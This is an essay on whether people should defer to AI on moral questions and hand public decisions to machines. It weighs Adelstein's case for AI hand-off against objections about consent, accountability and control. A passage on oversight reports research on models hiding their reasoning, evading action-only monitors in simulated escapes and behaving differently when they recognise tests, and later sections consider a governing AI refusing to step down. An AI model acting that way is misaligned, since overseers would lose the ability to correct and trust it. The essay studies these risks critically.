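Moor then considers three rules for limiting what computers decide, and rejects all of them:

| Computers should never make decisions that... | Moor's counterexample |
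|---|---|
| people want to make | A computer might diagnose illness so much better than people that using it would save many lives |
| people can make more competently | Some factory work or space travel is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it would be worth slightly worse decisions |
| people cannot override | Computers might drive far more safely than people, with accidents soaring whenever people took over |

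The only limit Moor accepts is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which should come first. His examples of basic goals include human life, happiness and the search for truth. People judge other decisions by these goals and have nothing further to judge the goals by. They want computers to serve their goals, so they should not let a computer change them, for instance by putting computers' welfare above people's. He thinks this limit would leave computers plenty to decide, since people rarely change their basic goals.

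Moor bases the limit on whose ends computers should serve, and does not claim that computers would choose ends badly. Someone who thinks people could be wrong about their basic goals may therefore ask why he judges computers by their competence in other decisions but not in choosing basic goals.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people can't keep to the limit, because of the nature of values and because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. Moor's example of computers that drive cars can illustrate this. A car that slows from 30 to 20 miles per hour near a school makes the children safer and the journey longer. Any choice of speed involves weighing safety against journey time, and Moor's limit covers such priorities. Engineers can set a general policy in advance, but they can't foresee every combination of circumstances,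 such as rain, parked vans and a passenger in labour.

This is a good objection to a rule that computers must never settle a question of priority, but not to a weaker rule that people should choose the main aims, inspect the trade-offs a computer makes on their behalf, and be able to change them. The weaker rule would also fit Moor's view that people remain responsible for asking what a computer is competent to do, what evidence there is of that competence, and why their own values favour using it.

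The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold think safety may require more than this. People often treat strangers and animals terribly, so a powerful machine that behaved like them would be dangerous. Price and Vold conclude that machines with general intelligence will need to be ethically better than people and to have moral authority. They see two problems. People would have to tell the machines what to aim for while disagreeing about it themselves, and machines that kept to higher standards might restrict people's choices, perhaps so skilfully that nobody noticed. Price and Vold point out that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves, but they doubt that everyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

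Their argument gives a strong reason to build machines that behave better than people do, but less reason to give those machines authority. A woman who never lies and gives half her income to the poor may be the best person in her street, but her neighbours don't have to do as she says.

### Google Morals

Philosophers had been arguing about moral deference between people for some years before chatbots became popular. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) links this debate to machines by imagining Google Morals, a phone app that would answer moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Users could ask it, for example, whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. Howell happily relies on Google Maps to find his way around New York, but he thinks there would be something wrong with relying on Google Morals, even for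 someone who knew it to be reliable.

Pierson and Gibert, in *Are there moral experts?*, interview the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who gives a similar pair of cases. In the first, a driver sensibly turns left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, tells him to. In the second, a vegetarian explains his diet by saying that eating meat seems fine to him but his wife told him it was immoral. Most people find this explanation strange.

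McGrath is interested in what she calls pure moral deference, in which two people know the same facts and one adopts the other's moral view because she thinks the other has better moral judgement. A student who accepts a historian's opinion about which Nazi was the worst is not deferring in this pure sense, because the student is relying on the historian's knowledge of what each of them did.

McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths. If there are, some people are probably better than others at finding them, and the others should defer to them, just as they defer to physicists. Yet moral deference seems odd. This might suggest that there are no moral truths, but McGrath doubts that deference seems odd because people believe there are none, since they argue about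 abortion as if there were a right answer.

McGrath thinks moral deference is no worse in principle than other kinds and can give people knowledge. The difficulty is finding the experts. Someone with no sense of direction can still discover who has a good one by seeing who gets lost. People have no similar way to check which of two philosophers who disagree about ethics is right, and a person with poor moral judgement will tend to choose advisers who share it.

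Two other explanations would make the oddness of moral deference less important. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed than oneself, which is suspicious on any subject. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks the standard examples mislead people. Some are about a person who doesn't know that killing the innocent is wrong, which is disturbing however she finds out. Others are about controversial questions on which nobody is a reliable source, or people who seem to be avoiding responsibility. These explanations probably cover many cases, but Google Morals is reliable by stipulation, and many people would still be uneasy about a decent adult who consulted it on everything.

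Howell thinks the unease about moral deference depends on what a person asks. A person might ask for facts, such as whether fish feel pain. A person might also ask how to apply values they already hold. For example, a believer who thinks he must not lie and must not dishonour his parents might ask a priest what to say if they ask whether they were good parents. Finally, a person might ask what to value in the first place. Howell finds this last kind of deference the most troubling, and it is close to what Moor wanted to forbid.

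### What Hills and Howell think is lost

Suppose a woman's mother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is. He died four years ago. The daughter asks Google Morals whether she should tell her mother this, and the answer is no. If the app is reliable, the daughter may now know what to do. But in the view of Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, she still lacks moral understanding, which consists of six abilities:

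1. Following someone else's explanation of why the act is right or wrong.
2. Explaining it in one's own words.
3. Drawing the moral conclusion from the reason for it.
4. Drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reason is slightly different.
5. Giving the reason, when one knows the conclusion.
6. Giving the right reason for the conclusion in a similar case.

The fourth ability matters most in practice. If the daughter should conceal the death because her mother would grieve all over again and forget the explanation by lunch, the answer may be different on a day when her mother is clear-headed and asks to visit the grave. A daughter who understood the reason would see this, but one who knew only the verdict would have to ask again, or might go on concealing the death when she should not.

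Hills also thinks that understanding is necessary for moral worth, which an action has when a person does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it because honesty is good for business. A third shopkeeper might give correct change because somebody told him it was right. He means well, but in Hills's view his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. But she accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who has one.

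Howell doubts that understanding is all that people lack when they defer on moral questions. He describes Urkel, who knows ethical theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel looks up his basic judgements on Google Morals, including whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain, and can then explain everything that follows from them. Ursula is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and has the appropriate feelings about it. Howell thinks Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks.

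According to Howell, Urkel's moral beliefs are disconnected from the rest of his character. Someone who takes an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may have no desire to hear it. Similarly, a person who learns from an app that she should give to the poor may resent every pound she gives. Howell faults the person in such cases, not her deference, which may be the best thing she can do.

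Hills replies that people's beliefs can be disconnected from their feelings even when they haven't deferred to anyone. A man may see for himself that helping the needy is right and still not care much. Accepting a true judgement on trust could also be a first step towards a better character. After a month of following the app's advice, the daughter might notice how calm the mornings have become and begin to understand why the advice was good.

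Her dependence on the app would be more worrying if she consulted it about everything. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that repeated deference is the problem, and that it is bad to the extent that it stops people exercising and developing their capacity to work out what to do. Mill said much the same about following custom. Covaci's argument seems the best explanation of why a lifetime of asking such questions would be harmful even though asking once about a sick mother is not. It also applies to asking which job to take or which paintings to like, so Covaci does not think morality is a special case.

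Deferring on moral questions also creates a problem when many people ask the same source. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, claims that understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail to explain why moral deference seems wrong, and looks for an explanation in how people govern morality together. If a thousand people each ask a friend, they will get different answers, with different mistakes, and can argue about them afterwards. If they all ask one app, they may all make the same mistake and have nobody left to point it out.

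### The risk of doing wrong

Hills and Howell are mostly concerned with the person who defers. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, starts from that person's duty, other things being equal, to minimise her risk of doing wrong. If someone else is more likely to be right, she can reduce that risk by deferring. Enoch concludes that moral deference is sometimes admirable and even obligatory.

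Suppose a manager has to make 50 decisions about which employees should lose their jobs. Her judgement of what is fair is wrong in three cases out of ten, and her colleague's is wrong in one out of ten. She will make about 15 unfair decisions if she decides for herself, but only about five if she defers to her colleague. She may learn something by deciding for herself, but it would be hard to justify that choice to the ten or so additional people she treats unfairly.

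Enoch agrees that moral deference seems odd, and attributes this to the emotions that usually go with moral judgements. A good manager worries about a particular employee's sick child, not only about avoiding whatever is wrong. Being told only that an act is wrong can make a manager want to avoid it, but doesn't supply the worry about the child. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about any evidence that shows an act is wrong without showing why.

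Enoch's position is therefore compatible with most of Howell's. The manager should defer, though it would be better if she didn't need to. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes a related point against Hills. Even if understanding is better than mere knowledge, it doesn't follow that people would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Refusing to look at the app's answer doesn't bring the daughter any closer to understanding what she should do about her mother.

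Enoch's argument works only if the other source is more likely to be right than the person deferring. If the colleague were wrong in four cases out of ten, the manager's duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing would be a reason not to defer. Somebody has to find out whether a real AI system meets this condition.

### How people rate AI's moral advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. Participants also rated moral explanations from a GPT model above those written by a representative sample of Americans.

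These results show that people may be willing to defer to AI on moral questions, but not that its advice is more accurate. The raters have to use their own moral judgement, and nobody has checked how accurate that is. Suppose popular opinion is right about 80 out of 100 yes-or-no dilemmas. An adviser that always repeats popular opinion gets 80 right, and the public agrees with all 100 answers. A better adviser gets 95 right, but the public rejects at least 15 of those, so it agrees with at most 85 of the 100 answers. If people rate advice by whether they agree with it, they will rate the worse adviser higher.

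An opponent of slavery would have received poor ratings in a town of slaveholders. Tone can also raise a rating. A letter that begins by praising the reader's honesty may seem more thoughtful than one that tells her to apologise to her sister, even if she should. The columnist's ratings have the same limitations, so the study doesn't show that he is the better guide either.

### Whether AI could find moral truths

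In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers whether AI could discover moral truths that people have missed. The blogger gives "maybe 60% odds" that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks such systems would likely at least come closer than people do.

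One of its arguments is that people already know things they can't verify. Nobody can prove that a leprechaun didn't appear in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanish, but people know it didn't happen. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for doing philosophy, yet they still acquired some philosophical knowledge, and AI developers could aim for it directly. Philosophy also requires few physical experiments, so progress might be fast.

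Bentham's Bulldog admits that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started from the wrong values could remain wrong. It might also need to feel pain to see why pain is bad. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues more firmly that a computer without consciousness or feelings can't understand the full weight of moral reasons. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn many human intuitions from human writing, and already agree that pointless agony is bad. This is a fair reply about accuracy, since a blind person can learn from others which colours clash, but it doesn't show that the system grasps what makes agony bad, which is the kind of understanding Hills has in mind.

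The 60 per cent figure is a personal estimate, not a calculation, of what is possible in principle. The post rates the philosophical answers of models at the time as better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students'. The estimate is therefore no reason to defer to a chatbot now, but it is a reason to look for ways of testing moral competence.

The post describes two plans for doing this. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people and machines recognising better philosophy than they can produce, as a reader can see that the philosopher Derek Parfit is brilliant without being able to write like him. But the AI agents that proposed scientific experiments in *rTaste* were worse at judging proposals than at making them.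 Mistakes would also accumulate from one round of grading to the next.

The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while others preferred simple theories. People would test the systems on questions whose answers they could check, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put moral questions to the ones that did best. This would identify good general habits of reasoning but might not identify good values, because a system could get the best scores on these tests without caring about anyone.

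Both plans could use agreement between systems as evidence. If systems with very different methods reach the same moral conclusion, it may be right, unless they all learned the same error from the same books. Agreement would be the strongest evidence if the systems reached the conclusion by different arguments and their training material mostly rejected it.

Some tests are possible now, without an agreed list of right answers:

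| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change details that shouldn't matter, such as names | At least one answer is wrong | The system may be consistently wrong |
| Describe a quarrel from each person's side in turn | The system favours whoever is asking | It may be impartial but have bad values |
| Check the facts behind the advice | The advice rests on a mistake | The facts may be right and the moral weighing wrong |
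| Ask about cases that nobody seriously doubts | The system lacks basic moral competence | It may fail on harder cases |

Howell's answer to the problem of finding experts supports the last test. A person who judges well on some matters can check an adviser's record on those, then defer to the adviser on matters where she is less sure. This inference is reasonable when the new questions resemble the old ones. A system that gives sound advice about broken promises between friends may deserve some trust about broken promises at work, but its record would be weak evidence that it gives sound advice about whether to create as many happy people as possible.

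### Asking for arguments

People can also use a machine without accepting its verdict. Hills does not object to moral advice if the person assesses it critically, and she thinks talking through a problem exercises moral understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* likewise distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding.

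The daughter could ask a system for the best reasons for and against telling her mother the truth. Her mother would suffer the loss again each morning if told, but she may once have made her children promise never to lie to her. The daughter can remember whether her mother asked for that promise and, if so, whether she was thinking of anything like this. Whatever the daughter decides, she will have a reason she can apply on the Sunday when her mother is lucid. This meets most of Hills's concerns but fewer of Howell's, because a good argument may convince the daughter without changing how she feels.

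The disadvantage of asking for arguments is that a person with poor judgement may reject the better one. Suppose that reading arguments reduces the manager's rate of unfair decisions from three in ten to two in ten. Over 50 decisions, she would treat about ten people unfairly, compared with five if she deferred to her colleague. When mistakes harm others and the other source is known to be better, deference is the right policy. Nobody has yet shown that AI's moral judgement is better in general, and high ratings can't show it, so asking for arguments is usually safer.

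Even then, persuasive arguments may be bad ones. Howell describes an ethicist called Alastair who can answer every objection and make his opponents look silly, but whose theory contains a subtle mistake. A system could be persuasive and mistaken in the same way. A user who reads only its case for one side may believe she has made up her own mind when she has only heard from a good advocate. She can partly protect herself by writing down her own view first, as the radiologist does, and by asking a different system for the opposing case.

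The same method could apply to ultimate goals. If a machine argues that people should care far more about the suffering of insects, and people examine the argument and accept it, they have changed their own goals, which is consistent with Moor's limit. The limit becomes harder to keep if the arguments grow too long for anyone to follow. A person who samples ten pages of a thousand-page proof that humanity should change its aims, and finds them sound, is still deferring to the machine on the other 990.

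## Handing public and high-stakes decisions to machines

A good record can justify taking a machine's advice, but it doesn't by itself establish a right to decide for others. A daughter who asks an app for advice about her mother can ignore the answer. When a government follows a machine's advice on prisons or pensions, it imposes the result on millions of people, including those who think the machine is wrong.

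### The navigator and the god among men

In the *Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over the helm, though none has studied navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, help themselves to the stores and turn the voyage into a drinking party. They dismiss the one man who has studied the winds and stars as a useless stargazer. Plato thinks cities treat philosophers this way.

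The story shows that a ship needs someone who can navigate, but not that the navigator should choose the port. If the owner has wine to sell in Sicily, a navigator who takes him to Egypt has overstepped, even if he sails well. Plato would answer that philosophers know what is good, so they know the right destination as well as the route. His argument then depends on philosophers having moral knowledge, which is much harder to check than whether a ship has reached Sicily.

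In *Politics*, Aristotle considers a person whose virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everyone else's. He says such a person would be like a god among men, and treating him as an equal would be unjust. Some cities exiled people who stood out too far. Aristotle thinks exiling such a person would be wrong in the best city, where the citizens' only option would be to obey him gladly as king for life.

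Aristotle's *Politics* also gives reasons to doubt that the most capable should rule. Many people together may judge better than one expert, just as a dinner to which everyone contributes can be better than one provided by a single host. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does. Aristotle also thought that rulers who surpass their subjects as gods surpass men were hard to find, so he wanted citizens to take turns ruling. A superintelligent machine might be the first candidate to surpass people by that much.

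### Estlund's objection

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that even a real candidate would need more than superior knowledge. In *Democratic Authority*, a book from 2008, he divides the case for rule by experts into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on who makes them.
2. A few people know that standard better than everyone else.
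3. Their knowledge entitles them to rule the rest.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. A doctor may know exactly what a man should eat, but she has no authority to make him eat it. Estlund holds that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Highly educated rulers might also share an unnoticed bias that could do more harm than their knowledge does good.

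He thinks accuracy matters too. If only fairness mattered, a city could decide everything by tossing a coin, and he defends democracy partly because it should do better than that. He compares democratic laws to a jury's verdict. A woman who is sure her neighbour is a thief may not lock him in her cellar, even if she is right and the jury that acquitted him was wrong.

Estlund also allows that an emergency can give someone authority without consent. Suppose that after a plane crash a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. He never agreed to obey her, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give her authority. Her authority covers only the rescue, not how he votes or spends his money afterwards.

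This allows machines to make some decisions. Reasonable people could all come to accept that a system predicts floods better than any official, and might let it close a flood barrier. They are much less likely to agree that a system can determine how many immigrants a country should admit.

### Adelstein's case for hand-off

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for transferring most high-stakes decisions to AI. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. He gives three reasons for handing off to systems that examine moral arguments and change their aims when the arguments are good enough.

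The first is virtue. Human beings evolved without anyone aiming to make them moral, whereas developers can aim for compassion and honesty directly. Adelstein thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if its preferences were coherent enough for the job. But pleasant answers are weak evidence of how a system would govern, because a chatbot that gives advice doesn't have to stay in office or defeat rivals.

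His second reason is intelligence. People may soon have to decide how to divide the resources of space without wasting most of them on competition, or how to stop small groups from threatening whole civilisations. Those decisions will depend partly on difficult questions of fact, which a superintelligence could get right more often than people.

The third is speed, because some threats may develop faster than people can respond. This is a good argument for letting machines act within limits people set in advance. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, under rules that people wrote and can change. Speed is a weaker argument for letting machines decide questions that can wait, such as what to do with other galaxies.

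Adelstein also believes that much depends on getting moral questions right. He compares three futures. In the best, AI systems discover the true morality and act on it. In the second, there is no true morality, but AI systems can still act on a compromise. Suppose that, after reflection, half of all people would want as much total happiness as possible, 30 per cent would give special weight to people who exist anyway, and 20 per cent would favour adding only lives above a certain quality. The AI systems would then decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would. In the third future, which he expects if there is no hand-off, nobody uses any moral theory to guide what happens.

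Adelstein guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10 per cent of the best future, and the unguided future less than 10 per cent of the compromise, or less than 1 per cent of the best. By these figures, a 2 per cent chance of the best future and a 98 per cent chance of an empty universe would be worth more than twice as much as the certainty of an unguided future. He doesn't recommend this gamble, but anyone who finds it reckless has a reason to distrust the figures.

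### The conditions and the evidence on oversight

Before people hand off most critical decisions, Adelstein wants AI systems to meet six conditions:

1. **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that they have no hidden motives, from studies of their inner workings or from good behaviour when they could get away with bad.
2. **Philosophical aptitude.** They care about finding moral truths, and they sometimes hold views that people don't.
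3. **No lock-in.** They remain willing to revise their values.
4. **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. **Intelligence.** They are far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions.
6. **Testing.** They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and people have then spent a period making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

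No one can show that current systems meet the first condition, and checking is becoming harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. It also reports that when researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

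Good behaviour in tests is also becoming weaker evidence. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI researchers say more capable models notice signs that a test is artificial and change their behaviour. Adelstein wants to see systems behave well when they have a real chance to misbehave, but a system that recognises a test may know it has no such chance.

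He replies that this is a reason to wait, not an objection in principle. He writes that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. This is a fair defence of hand-off as a distant aim. But his argument from speed is strongest when events move quickly, and that is when people have the least time to check whether his conditions are met.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check the developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands.

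In a letter Burnham had just received, the institute said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is a strong argument against handing over decisions now, but it can't support the word "always", because the evidence might improve. Burnham comes closer to a permanent reason when he says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future.

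The word "elected" matters here because a few people who ruled everyone else with obedient machines would also be humans in control of AI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's position with that of Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump's approach also leaves a human in charge, but without the outside checks that Burnham wants.

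### Consent and an equal say

One objection to handing decisions to machines is that people would lose their say over the laws they live under. Adelstein answers that voters already hand power to representatives, that few people object to denying children the vote, and that nobody thinks the public must approve each new cancer treatment. He finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions.

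His examples don't support a permanent hand-off to machines, because in each one the people affected keep some control or gain it later. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up and get the vote. Patients can refuse a cancer treatment, and they help elect the governments that fund the research. A permanent hand-off would take that control away. People could consent to it in a referendum, but they would also be deciding for descendants who had no vote.

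Adelstein compares handing decisions to machines with the way each generation leaves power to the next, often to people whose values it doesn't share. The comparison fits in that parents can't veto what their grandchildren will do. But a machine, unlike a generation of people, doesn't have to die and pass its power on.

In his most original reply, he argues for hand-off on grounds of equality. If AI systems become conscious, they could greatly outnumber people, and refusing them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than hand-off would. If they got the vote, they would soon make nearly all decisions, and no one would have had to abandon liberal principles. He adds that people could keep the solar system and leave AI to decide what happens everywhere else.

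A reader's comment beneath the essay on Forethought's site objects that people might not notice any difference between a despotic AI and an electorate that was 99 per cent digital. One reply is that a single voter has almost no power in any large democracy, but parties do need the votes of groups such as tenants, pensioners or a whole region. If 99 per cent of voters were digital, all humans together would make up only 1 per cent.

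Equal votes also work badly when somebody can manufacture voters. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and a company runs 200 million copies of one system. If every copy has a vote, the company's system has 80 per cent of the votes. A law could limit the number of copies, but election results would then depend on the limit.

Adelstein's last reply appeals to scale, citing an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. He reasons that hand-off could benefit billions of them for every person who lost a say. If digital minds can suffer, their potential numbers are a powerful reason to protect them. People can protect beings that have no vote, as they do with laws against animal cruelty, though Adelstein is right that they have done little for wild animals. People can also decide not to create digital minds in huge numbers until they know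 how to treat them.

### Values that people would not recognise

Reflective systems might reach conclusions that people find alien. An environmentalist who cares about forests, for example, may not want to give them up for whatever turns out to matter most. Adelstein answers that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, unless somebody locks in today's, which would be like letting the ancient Egyptians fix everyone's values for ever. He would rather the changes follow careful thought than favour whichever values spread fastest.

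This is a good argument against preserving every current value, but people can accept change without handing control of it to machines. They gave up slavery after long arguments that changed many minds. Adelstein expects such progress to be too slow and too limited, because people seldom act on moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient.

He also argues that people have a reason to pursue what they would want if they thought more carefully. If a woman would refuse a drink if she knew it was poisoned, she has a reason to refuse it now. One reader asked an AI to criticise the essay and posted the result in the comments. According to the critique, learning about the poison doesn't change the woman's aim, which is to stay alive, whereas moral reflection might change her aims themselves, and she may not want to become a person with those new aims.

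Another comment on the Forethought page raises a problem for the first condition, which is that a system aligned with human values seems to have no reason to adopt a morality that conflicts with them. Adelstein would direct the systems to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among human values. A system could follow that instruction faithfully and still propose something that shocks everyone. People would then need to know whether it had found a moral truth or made a mistake. Adelstein's answer is to ask the system, once people have good evidence that it is skilled at philosophy. This answer depends on that evidence, and nobody yet knows how to test a system's moral judgement on questions that people can't answer.

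### Contesting a decision and answering for it

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of crimes such as theft and false accounting. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system that reported money missing. Courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the accused had little access to the records that might have provided it. Some went to prison long before a High Court judge ruled in 2019 that the software contained serious faults.

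The Horizon case shows why people accused on a machine's evidence need a way to challenge it. Horizon was a poor system, so the case doesn't show that people should distrust good ones, but even a system that is right 99 times in 100 may be wrong about a particular person, who often knows things that the system does not. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), the researcher Johann Laux gives the example of a system that predicts whether someone will commit a crime and raises or lowers his score because of where he lives. A man with a high score might want to argue that his neighbours' crimes are no evidence about him, but he can't unless someone tells him what the score is based on.

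The best reply in favor of handing decisions to machines is that machines could also handle challenges to those decisions. One system could give reasons for its decision, and a second, from another developer, could hear the appeal within minutes. This would be better than what many courts offer now, provided the stated reasons were the real ones and the two systems didn't make the same errors.

Handing public decisions to a machine would leave no one to answer for the results. When a minister introduces a bad system, voters can remove her, which gives her successor a reason to be more careful. People could complain to a machine but would have no comparable power over it. Adelstein might say that a virtuous machine needs no such threat. That may be so, but people would be relying on its virtue and could do nothing if they were wrong about it.

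### Who can change the system

Companies and governments would have strong reasons to want control of any AI that governed, and Adelstein suggests two safeguards. An international project could build the systems, under rules against serving any narrow interest. Governments could also require the leading models from rival companies to agree before a plan went ahead, while human and AI investigators checked for collusion. The second safeguard is useful because someone who gained control of one model could block plans but couldn't get one approved.

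A critic in the comments objects that companies and states could use their control over AI systems to capture every institution those systems ran. Adelstein replies that systems controlled by corporations or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The critic answers that a company could make a system virtuous to encourage people to hand institutions over to it, and then seize control of it. The critic is right that good character doesn't protect a system from someone who can edit it. Developers could make the system impossible to edit, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. Any method of correcting a governing AI gives power to whoever controls the method. Constitutions reduce a similar danger by requiring several bodies to approve an amendment, and changes to an AI could require the same kind of approval.

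The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave whose good-natured master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only as long as the master allows it, so he has reason to watch the master's moods and keep him happy. Pettit concludes that the slave is not free, because freedom requires that nobody have unchecked power to interfere. People governed by a machine they couldn't remove would be in a similar position, even if safeguards kept it benevolent and they had more choice in daily life than they have now.

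Adelstein would make an early hand-off reversible through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, that let people take power back. This would help if the machine were well-meaning but mistaken, since it would presumably step down when the law required. People would need the process most if the machine's values had gone wrong, but then it might refuse to step down, and people can't use the law to remove a ruler that controls the police and the power stations.

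In an interview with Forethought, Adelstein discussed whether hand-off should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The argument for an irreversible hand-off is that people might otherwise panic and take back control at the worst moment. But Odysseus knew what the temptation was and roughly how long it would last, and his crew untied him once they had passed the island.

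### Losing control without deciding to

People might lose control to AI without choosing to give it up. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not require any machine to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes and often respond less to their demands.

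The changes can also reinforce one another. Firms that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that suit them, and those laws may speed up the replacement of workers. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, because a firm that keeps its human staff while its rivals automate may go bankrupt, and a country that slows down may fall behind its neighbours. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as described by the House of Lords Library, calls a similar danger "passive loss of control", in which people stop exercising proper oversight even though no system has done anything to escape it.

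Adelstein shares the worry when the systems taking over are amoral profit-maximisers. But he thinks a good hand-off might look much like gradual disempowerment, except that the systems would be morally scrupulous, and he is wary of making it harder for AI to take government decisions. He also expects clear moments of choice when people could check whether his six conditions are met, since somebody would eventually have to give AI control of the legal system.

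There may be no single moment when people hand a decision to a machine. Suppose a judge uses a system to draft her rulings. In the first year she rewrites a third of them. By the fifth year she has 60 cases a day because the court has cut its staff, and she signs every draft without changes. The law still gives her the decision, and nobody voted to transfer it. If people want to check conditions before a handoff, they need to set triggers in advance, such as a review whenever judges change fewer than one draft in 20.

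### Advice, appeal and recall

People don't have to choose between deciding everything themselves and handing nearly everything over:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A person, after hearing the machine | People disagree about aims and have time to think | The person may ignore good advice or approve everything unread |
| Decision with appeal | The machine, unless someone affected objects | There are many similar cases, and those affected know the facts | People who don't know that the machine harmed them won't appeal |
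| Revocable delegation | The machine, within limits and for a fixed period | Decisions must be fast, and people can check the results later | People may lose the skill or the means to take the power back |

Adelstein accepts limiting machines to an advisory role only as a temporary stage. In chess, there was a period when a person and a program together could beat a stronger program. He thinks that once AI is much better than people, a human veto will do harm, as it would if a beginner could veto the moves of the champion Magnus Carlsen. Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments that support him, in which people working with a machine more accurate than they were usually did worse than the machine alone.

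But the chess example assumes that everyone agrees on the aim of winning. A mother who hires Carlsen to teach her son should leave the choice of openings to Carlsen, but she can still decide when her son goes to bed, because that decision involves other aims. Having a machine advise and a person decide suits only this second kind of decision, and it works only if the person has time to disagree, as the judge with 60 cases a day does not.

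Appeals can improve results even when the people who hear them are less accurate than the machine. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims. It wrongly refuses 200 and wrongly approves 200, so it is right 96 per cent of the time. Appeals come from 150 of the people it wrongly refused and 300 of those it correctly refused. A human panel that is right 90 per cent of the time hears these 450 cases. It corrects 135 wrongful refusals and wrongly overturns 30 correct ones. Total mistakes fall from 400 to 295. If the panel had decided all 10,000 claims, it would have made about 1,000 mistakes.

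The panel helps because the machine is more likely to have made a mistake in the case of someone who believes it wronged them than in a random claimant's case. In this example, the machine was wrong in a third of the appealed cases. Nobody appealed the 200 wrongful approvals, so an appeals system also needs random checks to catch errors that benefit the claimant.

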